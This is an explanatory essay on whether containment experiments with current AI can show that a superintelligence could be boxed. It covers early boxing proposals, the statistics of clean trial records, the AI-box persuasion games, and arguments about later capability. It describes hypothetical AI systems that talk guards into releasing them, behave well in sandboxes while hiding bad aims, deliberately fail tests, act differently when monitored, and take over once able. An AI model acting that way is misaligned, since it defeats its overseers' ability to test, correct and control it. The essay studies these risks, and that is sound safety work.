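# Do containment experiments on today's AI models tell us whether a superintelligence could be contained?

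## What a containment experiment is and what it can show

Containment means restricting what an AI system can reach or affect, so that it stays harmless whatever its goals are. Some writers call this "boxing" or "confinement". The restrictions may be technical, such as a computer with no internet connection, or procedural, such as a rule that a person must approve each action in advance. Containment is separate from alignment, the attempt to give a system goals that people would endorse. If alignment succeeded perfectly, containment would be unnecessary.

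A containment experiment tests whether such restrictions hold. Researchers place an AI system under them, often with a task or motive that conflicts with them, and record whether it gets out. Sometimes a person plays the AI. In role-playing games listed on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin played the AI and talked many of their human guards into releasing them. The guard is called the overseer and can be a person, a team or another AI model. The capability gap is how much more able the contained system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement as a game between "capability-mismatched players" and measures the mismatch with ratings borrowed from chess.

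People worry most about the gap between humans and a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests counting a system as superintelligent if it exceeds the cleverest human in intelligence by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. Nobody has such a system to experiment on, so every containment experiment uses a weaker one, and it is hard to know how far the results would apply to a superintelligence.

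### Early proposals for a box

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) proposed that developers create the first AI systems at or above human level inside simulated worlds and watch how they behave before giving them access to the real one. Ideally, such a world would be "leakproof", meaning that nothing the system did inside it could affect anything outside.

Chalmers then argued that confining a superintelligence in a leakproof simulated world is almost certainly impossible. A simulation is useless unless somebody observes it, and once somebody does, information gets out. The observers can also release the system, so it only has to make them want to. A superintelligence that could talk to its makers would work out what to tell them. One that could not talk to them, but had read human texts, could still model human psychology well enough to behave in whatever way would get it released. A leakproof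 world therefore has to stop information from leaking in as well as out. (Today's language models already fail that condition, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing.) Even a system kept in ignorance of its makers might infer something about them from quirks in the design of its world.

He still recommended the method. He thought its prospects were better with early systems, and that observing them in a virtual world was safer than starting with a robot body. Their makers could remove the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication, if the systems turned out well, or leave them in isolation if they didn't. This advice is consistent with the pessimism about superintelligence, as long as nobody treats success with early systems as a forecast for later ones.

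*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", a narrower design that only answers questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with so restricted a machine. The design is attractive because the overseer has a single channel to watch. But answers are useful because people act on them, so an oracle can still affect the world through that channel, and one with goals of its own could choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

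Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) took a more practical approach, from computer security, in *The AGI Containment Problem*. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across most mental tasks. In their account, containment has to stop the system from tampering with its environment and keep researchers' observations of it trustworthy. If a system can edit its own logs, a log that shows no misbehaviour is not evidence that the system behaved well, and the experiment has failed even if the system never leaves the machine.

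Their list of requirements follows from those two jobs. A container should block every channel the developers did not intend and protect the records of what the system did. It should include tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down. The system should not be able to remove these checks or study them in detail. Researchers should be able to rerun a test and get the same result, and to return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Tests running side by side should not be able to communicate. Disconnecting the machine from the internet removes some channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware.

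Babcock and colleagues also noticed a circularity. Researchers learn a system's abilities and goals mainly by testing it, but testing a capable enough system is itself dangerous, so they may not be able to find out safely whether testing is safe. They gave the example of an imaginary AGI whose only aim is a high score in a Super Mario game. It treats the game's bugs as part of its environment, and in pursuit of points it ends up outside the game, running on the server that hosts it. An AGI with this goal and enough ability could escape without any malice.

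Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy called a container light, medium or heavy according to how much it hampers the people using the system. Allowing an AI to reply only by picking from a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment. It deals with the danger of persuasion but makes the system much less useful and much harder to study. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they reported that critical security flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major isolation product they checked. They saw no reason to think any of these products would withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. They regarded containment as a tool for testing systems while researchers work on more durable kinds of safety, not as a long-term solution.

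### Three conclusions from one clean record

Suppose a team runs a contained system 300 times and it never escapes. A reader might conclude that this system rarely escapes under these conditions, that it will rarely escape in real use, or that a much more capable system would also rarely escape. People move from one of these conclusions to another without noticing, partly because "the containment held" can describe all three.

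*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a bounded, instrumented experiment around a system, of which the isolating software is only one part. According to the paper, a fixed benchmark alone gives a comparable measurement of some narrow property but cannot establish that a system is safe in deployment. A testbed alone gives repeatable results but cannot establish anything general beyond the hardware, software and workload in it. The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on, so even a large number of trials cannot make up for a missing argument elsewhere.

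### From the trials to the tested system

Let *p* be the chance that the system escapes in any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no escape in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a result counts as surprising when its chance is 5% or less, 300 trials without an escape would be surprising once *p* reached just under 1%, which is the solution to (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

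The limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. For the 300 trials here, that gives 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it is a standard tool in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For AI testing, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the exact number of clean trials required at a 1% rate.

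No escapes in 300 independent trials puts the escape rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test like this would find no escapes at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate is zero, or even close to zero. For several possible true rates, the table shows the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 trials and the number of escapes to expect if the system then ran 100,000 times under the same conditions.

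| True escape rate | Chance of 300 clean trials | Expected escapes in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to turn test results for language models into expected failures in service. A system that escapes once in a thousand runs would pass the 300-trial test about three times in four. Whether 100 escapes would matter depends on what escaped, and even one is too many if the system is dangerous enough.

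More trials help, but ruling out rare failures takes a great many. Engels and colleagues mention that US rules require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. To support a figure like that from a clean record alone, a team would need about 300,000 hours without a failure. Kaur makes the same point by considering how much a clean record should change someone's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a model's rate of harmful output is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts should lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur does not conclude that testing is pointless, and a clean record is much better evidence against common failures. If the two candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same run cuts the odds on the worse one by a factor of nearly 14.

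All this assumes that the trials are independent and that the team would have noticed an escape. If a system works out that it is being tested and settles on a single policy for tests, 300 trials may amount to one decision observed 300 times, and Kaur warns that adding trials cannot then add much information. On detection, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to containment experiments. The team would count an undetected escape as a success for containment, which is why Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy include trustworthy observation in the definition.

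### From the test to real use

The *p* in the calculation is the escape rate under the conditions of the trial. In real use, the system may have different tools, longer tasks and a less attentive overseer, any of which can change the rate. The formula does not connect the two rates, so running 3,000 trials instead of 300 would narrow the estimate of the test rate tenfold without reducing the uncertainty about how much the rate in use differs from it.

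Besides a large enough sample, Kaur asks that the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in deployment, and that a pass reflect some underlying property of the system rather than its having learned to pass the test. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in the real world, because the simulation had idealised the gripper and the timing. More runs in that simulator would have repeated the same mistake.

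In one of the containment games that Engels and colleagues built, one language model plays an AI trying to break out of a fictional company, another plays the monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped. The researchers caution that role-playing an escape differs significantly from escaping. A model might tell a convincing story about getting out without being able to do it.

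What an experiment shows also depends on how tightly it restricts the system. If a system stays contained when it can only answer multiple-choice questions, that is no evidence that it would stay contained with a web browser and access to a company's files. The second setup is closer to what customers pay for.

### From that system to a much more capable one

A claim about a superintelligence concerns a different system from the one tested. The escape rate applies only to one system, one set of restrictions and one overseer, and the formula has no term for capability. A club player who beats 300 beginners in a row has good evidence about the next beginner, but has never played a grandmaster. Kaur's conditions do not solve this problem, because they concern the same model in the test and in deployment.

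Applying findings from a weak system to a strong one requires a further premise about how the chance of escape changes as the capability gap grows. Early writers disagreed about this. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would understand people so well that its release would be nearly certain. Babcock and colleagues thought experiments could feasibly teach us about AGI if its abilities rose gradually, though they acknowledged that it might become capable of new and unwelcome plans as it surpassed its makers. If its abilities jumped, there might be little time to learn anything.

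If a weak AI system escapes, a stronger one that can do everything the weak one can would presumably escape from the same box, unless someone had repaired the box in the meantime. But if the weak system fails to escape, we can't infer that a stronger one would also fail.

Most of the disagreement about containment experiments is over that further premise, and there are four views. The first is that results from weaker systems do not carry over, because a superintelligence would have options that no weaker system could reveal, and overseers might get no second chance after a failure. The second is that evidence builds up step by step, as researchers test each generation of systems and apply what they learn to the next, which is only slightly different. The third is that the answer depends on the capability gap, so researchers should measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. The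 fourth is that no number of trials could settle the matter, only a mathematical proof that a container holds or that none can.

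## The AI-box experiment

In the best-known early containment experiments, held in March and July 2002, a human played the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took the role of a superintelligence confined to a computer. Each time, he talked by text chat with a man who could let him out and fully intended to refuse, but both men let him out.

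### The claim in dispute

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message posted to a mailing list that July, begins with an argument evidently familiar to its readers. One person proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are satisfied that it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less clever than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, roughly what people now call a superintelligence, would persuade its programmers to let it out. The second person adds that better hardware would not help because the weak point is the people. The first person still insists that he can always refuse, whatever the AI says.

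Nobody could test the second person's claim directly. The first person's was easier to test, because someone who believes that no mind could persuade him must also believe that a clever human couldn't, and a human could try. Yudkowsky explained the purpose of the exercise in a reply to a sceptic on the list on 7 July 2002. People kept telling him that they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would convince them against their will, and he wanted to show them that they were wrong.

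### The rules and the reasons for them

Before the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. One person plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, this experiment's name for the overseer. They communicate only by text. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum agreed in advance.

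The AI player may lie freely but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, so bribing the gatekeeper with actual money is out. The release also has to be deliberate. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky's reason was that he was defending a very strong claim, that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and a win by bribery or trickery would not have supported it. (In real containment, of course, an escape by trickery is still an escape.)

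The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, and can't end the game early by threatening to destroy the hardware at the first plea for freedom. The gatekeeper also can't stall by demanding something like a cure for cancer, because the AI player can say "here it is" and both sides assume that it works. The AI player supplies the result of any test or inspection too because, in theory, a sufficiently advanced system could disguise its own code. The gatekeeper doesn't have to care about any of this, and may answer with logic, bad logic or flat refusal, or drop out of character. The rules require the gatekeeper to engage because the claim being tested was that a person resolved to refuse would keep refusing while the AI talked, and someone who spent the two hours listening to music wouldn't be testing that.

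The gatekeeper must listen for at least two hours. According to Yudkowsky's message of 8 July 2002, the AI player can continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay, and the second game lasted about four hours.

A single gatekeeper has both the physical power and the recognised right to open the box. Yudkowsky granted that a real AI might have more success persuading a night janitor who had a mobile phone, but that would show only that security was lax. The gatekeeper may make up advice from friends and require the AI player to answer it, but may not consult real friends or insist on a committee.

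The gatekeeper also settles disputes about the rules and sends the message announcing a release. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky thought that getting this consent would itself be informative.

Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in a message of 9 July 2002 that everyone who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that. He expected secrecy to make it harder for people who believed in boxing to persuade themselves they were immune.

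Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be balanced. When Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, suggested running it with his role-playing group, Yudkowsky replied that role-players want both sides to have a chance. In the experiment, it would have been "a fair answer to the question" if the AI's side had no chance.

### The record

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Terms | Result |
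|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002, $10 at stake | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002, $20 at stake | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three people who offered to play for money | Thousands of dollars at stake | Released once, refused twice |
| Justin Corwin | People he approached, 26 games | No time limit | Released in many games, not all |
| Ron Garret | One person | October 2008, two hours | Refused |
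| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013, altered rules | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch, a housemate | No money, about four hours | Released |

*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on attempting things that look hopeless, describes the three expensive games. People had begun offering Yudkowsky sums such as $5,000 if he could get out of the box. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said very little about his methods, except that he got out "the hard way", without bribery or any special trick.

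LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, reports the largest series, Corwin's, in its reference entry *AI Boxing*. Corwin picked his subjects, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him.

The next player, Tuxedage, thought the original rules favored the gatekeeper too much, and in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* banned one-letter replies and browsing other websites during the game. Of the two wins in the title, one was as gatekeeper and the other was as the AI, against SoundLogic, who had volunteered partly out of curiosity about what argument could work. Asked later whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it did not, which would have been too late with a real system. Tuxedage had lost as the AI earlier in 2013, lost twice more that September, and by the end of the year reported a record of three wins and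 three losses.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes agreeing to play, believing that only a superintelligence could beat them. The two players typed to each other from separate rooms of the home they shared. The game ran well past two hours, and Datawitch finished it exhausted and hardly able to believe they had lost.

### From a person to a superintelligence

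The argument from these games is that if a human player, by typing, has sometimes persuaded a gatekeeper who was determined to refuse, a more capable superintelligence could sometimes win its release too.

Containment can fail even if an AI only sometimes persuades people to release it, because the risk accumulates over many conversations. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be about 63%. An overseer who talks to the system once every working day would reach a hundred conversations in about five months.

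One real release refutes the claim that nobody could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, but a gatekeeper's win shows little about whether a superintelligence could be contained, because a human played the AI. Datawitch agrees that a win would not have shown much about holding out against a real superintelligence. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008) describes trying to get out and failing, yet he came away convinced that a transhuman AI "would have no trouble". He may well be right, but the result of his game doesn't support that conclusion.

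This makes Yudkowsky's remark about a fair answer too generous to his own experiment, which could count against his opponents' view but hardly against his. If he had lost every game, the results would have shown only that he couldn't talk his way out of the box. He would have kept his belief about transhuman AI, and reasonably so.

A single release also refutes less than it seems to. McFadzean knew that Russell had let Yudkowsky out, but objected that this wasn't proof, since he was still sure that nothing could persuade him. The objection was logically sound, because Russell's giving in showed nothing directly about McFadzean. Then McFadzean gave in too. The releases are therefore most useful as evidence about how well people can predict whether they would give in. Several people were certain they would hold out, and their certainty was a poor guide, though not a worthless one, since two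 of the gatekeepers who played for large sums did hold out.

The record is a very weak measure of how often a person playing the AI can persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky was released in three of five games, or 60%, but the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If the true rate were only about 15%, three or more releases in five games would still happen about one time in forty, and if it were about 95%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval also assumes that players were drawn at random and that the chance of release was the same in every game, and neither was true of Yudkowsky's games. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his protocol page and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none.

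An anecdote can still refute a universal claim if it is true and describes the kind of case the claim covers. Most criticism is about whether the games meet one of these two conditions.

### Secrecy

Before his own game, Garret was the most persistent critic of the secrecy rule. In comments on LessWrong, he called keeping experimental data secret "anathema to science". He argued that outsiders had only the players' word and could not rule out that the two had agreed on a story. One gatekeeper wrote that there had been no unfair tricks and that both players had followed the spirit of the rules. Garret asked how anyone could know that this was true, or that the gatekeeper existed.

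The same doubt came up in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum. A user called Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but admitted that this only shifted the question to whether he himself was credible.

Outright fraud seems unlikely. Somebody staging wins would have had little reason to play two more games for thousands of dollars, lose them and report the losses publicly. In Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

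Even if these replies are right, a gatekeeper might sincerely release the AI for a reason that would never persuade a real guard, such as that it was a game or that a release would make a better story. The players might also agree, for reasons outside the game, to report a release that never happened. One commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a transcript would let readers look for such things, and that "I let the AI out" is rather thin evidence without one. Because the rules keep the transcript secret, readers lack what they need to judge whether the result generalises.

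Keeping the logs secret does have a better defence than the one Yudkowsky first gave. One of the two players in the Datawitch game said that they had typed things they would not want published, and that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has a new reason to hold out, to avoid looking foolish. The commenter suggested a compromise in which a trusted outsider would read the log and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether anything from outside the game had decided the result.

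Others wanted the transcripts for a practical reason. Byzantine Laser thought a list of successful approaches would help in designing defences. Arenamontanus answered that this would be like chimpanzees building a trap for humans and testing it on chimpanzees. Such a list would include only approaches that people can think of.

### Who plays, and which games people hear about

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a safety strategy and said that they could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. This was a sensible way to choose opponents for a dispute, but the results are a poor guide to how guards in general would behave. The policy may have made his task harder, because these people had publicly committed themselves, but it may also have made it easier, because people who debate superintelligence on mailing lists take strange arguments seriously.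 A commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether the forum's members were losing for that reason, and whether the general public would simply refuse to release the AI.

Yudkowsky's later opponents offered him thousands of dollars to play. He thought they were merely curious, and he accepted because the money tempted him. Corwin's subjects did not volunteer, which rules out self-selection, but Corwin still chose whom to ask.

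Selection applies to the AI's side as well. Few people want that part, and those who take it probably think they are good at it. For the argument from lesser to greater this hardly matters, since a superintelligence would presumably outdo the best human persuader and not just the average one. (Nor does the part still need a human: Jack Clark's newsletter describes a paper that found language models more persuasive than people paid to persuade.)

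Nobody knows how many games people have played. Gatekeeper wins may be underreported, because two hours of refusing makes a dull write-up. In the comments on Datawitch's post, at least two people mentioned in passing that they had once won as gatekeeper, and one asked whether such wins go unreported. If gatekeepers lost 5% of 200 games, there would be 10 releases and 190 refusals. If every release but only one refusal in ten were written up, readers would see 10 releases and 19 refusals, and gatekeepers would appear to lose 34% of games.

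Yudkowsky's page is a small example of this. It lists his two wins from 2002, but he never got round to adding the other three games. Anyone who read only that page would think he had won two out of two, and a commenter on the 2008 essay said he had known only of the successes until then.

Tuxedage, apparently unaware of Corwin's games, believed that only two AI players had ever won in a great many attempts, and told would-be gatekeepers that they should win by default. Unrecorded refusals make any estimate of the release rate nearly worthless, but ten real releases would still show that releases happen.

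### Ten dollars

The gatekeepers in 2002 stood to lose $10 or $20, and everyone knew that no dangerous machine was involved. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, asked at the time how committed they could have been and what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that readers could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

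Higher money stakes seem to have made gatekeepers less likely to release the AI, but five games are too few to be sure. Both low-stakes games ended in release, and only one of the three high-stakes games did. The gatekeeper who lost that game later said that he had meant to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. If stakes made no difference and the three releases fell among the five games by chance, both low-stakes games would end in release three times in ten.

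Some gatekeepers have offered to raise the stakes. In a comment on Datawitch's post, one offered to bet at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000 and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of being released would make money on average.

Datawitch answers the objection by listing what the game makes easier for the gatekeeper. It lasts a few hours, whereas a real guard would have the job every day. Only a voluntary release counts. The opponent isn't superintelligent. Datawitch claims only that wins by the AI player despite these handicaps are weak evidence that a superintelligence could manage it, not that the handicaps exactly cancel the low stakes. That seems about right. Higher stakes also would not all push towards refusal. In the game, the cure for cancer is imaginary and the gatekeeper gains nothing by opening the box,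 but a real system might have real benefits to offer.

### No second opinion

In the forum thread, Arenamontanus credited a colleague with a counterexample to the boxing games: prisoners argue for their release all the time, but very few talk their way out. Arenamontanus explained that a jail is a system rather than a single decision-maker, so it can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a persuaded guard still has to get the prisoner past someone at the front door who has never spoken to the prisoner.

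The protocol rules all of this out. Replying to Colin Hales, another member of the list, Yudkowsky dismissed proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, as moot if one could clearly show that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box". But each of his games had only one human guarding the box. This objection is stronger than the others because it concerns the container itself. The argument from lesser to greater works only if the box stays the same, so it doesn't extend to a box with three independent locks.

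How much extra gatekeepers help depends on whether they fail independently. If a persuader succeeds with any one gatekeeper 60% of the time and three must agree to a release, the chance of release is about 22% when their decisions are independent, but stays at 60% when whatever persuades one persuades all three. Nobody knows where real committees lie between those figures, or whether a superintelligence could push them towards 60%. Arenamontanus called it "another matter" whether a system that holds prisoners would hold an AI. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions for future testing, including one in which the AI may speak privately to each member, and told readers who wanted to try them that they were on their own. None of the games in the table used a committee.

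Another forum user, Decivre, suggested the simpler fix of giving the person who talks to the AI no power to release it, just as prison psychologists talk to inmates without holding the keys. Arenamontanus raised the same difficulty that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had, that somebody could still run a program the AI had written or follow its harmless-looking advice.

In the same thread, Arenamontanus wanted researchers to do the experiment properly, publish it without the secrecy, and find out whether an AI player can persuade a group to let it out. Estimating a release rate near 60% to within ten percentage points either way would take roughly 90 games, with players drawn at random and every result reported. He did not expect anyone to hurry, because he thought the people best placed to run the experiment had already convinced themselves and felt they had more productive things to do.

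## The view that results from weaker systems do not carry over

Some people think that experiments in which an AI model stays in its box tell us little about whether a superintelligence could be contained. In the same way, a gatekeeper who held out against Yudkowsky learned little about whether anyone could hold out against a superintelligence. They have two separate reasons. First, a capable system with bad aims would have a motive to behave well in tests. Second, people could not survive a failure in the case that matters most, so they can never rehearse it in full.

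### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, gave the best-known version of the first reason in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a society draws the wrong conclusion from good data. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill bystanders. Engineers make the machines smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a system with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox. The system cooperates, and cooperates more as the researchers raise its intelligence, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

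The trend in the story was real, but it reversed: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. A weak system whose aims conflict with its makers' has reason to cooperate, because they can shut it down or change it. It loses that reason once nobody can stop it.

Good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of good aims, because systems with bad aims would show it too. How weak depends on how often a system with bad aims would misbehave during testing. Suppose researchers initially think a system is equally likely to have good aims, and never misbehave, or to have bad aims. If a system with bad aims would misbehave once in 50 trials on average, 300 clean trials lower the probability of bad aims from 50% to about 0.2%. If it would misbehave once in 1,000 trials, the same record lowers the probability only to about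 43%. If it would never misbehave during testing, the probability stays at 50% however many trials they run. A more capable deceiver presumably misbehaves less often in tests, so a clean record is the weakest evidence about the systems people most want to understand.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. A system might accept its own shutdown if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It could malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who studied the failure would draw a false lesson and trust the next system more. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) quotes other passages from Bostrom's book, in which a system deliberately fails the harder tests to avoid causing alarm, or adjusts its thinking because it suspects that people are monitoring it. Bostrom does allow for a brief moment after a system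 first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides the thought.

One version of this argument does not depend on deceit. Suppose a system's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it is helpful and earns money because that is the best method available. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It behaved well in the sandbox because it had fewer options, and it was sincere, so a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong.

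The treacherous turn matters more for containment experiments that test whether a system is willing to escape than for those that test whether it is able to. If researchers left a way out and the system stayed inside, the treacherous turn is a direct objection to being reassured by that. If they told the system to try as hard as it could to escape and it failed, its private aims matter less, as long as it really tried.

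### Before and After

The second reason comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute under a later name). Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the development of AI into a time Before any system could kill everyone and a time After. They explain the division at more length in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

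1. If AI keeps improving, some system or group of systems will eventually be able to kill or permanently overpower humanity if it tries.
2. Before that point, people survive their failures and can correct them. After it, one sufficiently bad failure ends the chance to correct anything.
3. So any safeguard that has to work After will have had all its testing Before.
4. Success Before is a poor guide to success After, and nobody understands AI minds well enough to make up for this.
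5. So nobody should build such a system with anything like today's methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment, but a container is a safeguard too, and the argument applies to it with little change.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Anyone who expects such powerful systems will find the earlier premises hard to deny, but those premises prove very little by themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, shows why in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. A "critical try" is one where failure can't be corrected. In a sense, the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since a drinker who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned doesn't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because experience with other bottles is a good guide to this one. Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time,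 as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions similar enough. Whether they can do that with AI is a separate question from whether they get only one try.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 4 mainly by arguing that a system's options change as it becomes more capable. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator, and first tries him out as mock dictator of his town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI system that researchers can safely test is in Bob's position, because it can find no realistic way to win.

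Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fooling a system into thinking it had that chance would only test systems gullible enough to believe it. Being told about a weapon or an escape route is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers would also need a theory connecting the mind they tested to the later one, which other AI systems might have designed. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say such a theory is impossible, only that it is far beyond what anyone has now.

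Proponents of this view compare containment results from today's models to Newtonian mechanics, which had a long record of correct predictions but would have been badly wrong about objects moving at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The comparison shows that a theory can pass many tests and still fail under new conditions, but not that it usually will. Newton's laws did carry over from falling objects on Earth to the Moon and most of the planets.

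Containment complicates the first premise. Carlsmith says that a system able to take over has a "decisive strategic advantage", and that from then on safety depends on what the system chooses rather than on what it can do. A box is meant to keep a system from reaching that position. If the box held, a superintelligence inside it would have no such advantage, and the people outside would still be in Before. But they would be relying on the box, for the first time, to hold something that could overpower them if it got out, and that would itself be a critical try.

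### A gradual approach changes less than it seems to

Critics often assume that the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect a sharp line between Before and After when most technologies develop in increments. They say Microsoft is already somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle region, where people can notice problems and fix them. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar objection to the book.

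Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even if the move from one situation to the other is smooth, lessons from the first must still hold in the second. He returned to the point in May 2026 in a long and bad-tempered essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Most of his examples are gradual processes. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest one battalion after another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next. NASA's Mars Observer probe flew for eleven months before engineers lost contact with it, three days short of Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours had been leaking into its feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The leak was gradual, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of it in zero gravity.

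The example closest to containment is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections. Similarly, a shutdown switch or tripwire on an AI system lets people recover from many errors, but not from one that disables the safeguard itself.

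Smooth progress could still end in a sudden takeover. Suppose the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed rises from zero by one percentage point a month, and a patient system waits until it reaches 90%. Researchers would watch capability rise for seven and a half years without seeing an attempt. A less patient system, worried that a newer model would replace it, might try at 10% and probably fail, which would give researchers a useful warning. People who expect evidence to build up gradually are in effect assuming that some systems will be impatient enough to try early and fail.

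Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach something. He says Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without what NASA had learned from earlier probes, but that NASA had not learned enough. Having only one try does not in itself make failure likely, since Germany also had one try at invading France in 1940 and succeeded.

### Which critical try?

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems might come to hold a decisive advantage, each with its own first critical try.

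| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | Prospects for preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries, without help from other AI systems | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Coordination | Several systems are able to act together, and do | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
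| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to respond to each case |

Premise 1 needs only one of these to come about. People usually picture a single superintelligence in a single box, but Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for several. They reply to the suggestion that several could police one another by saying that the policing scheme would itself have to work the first time.

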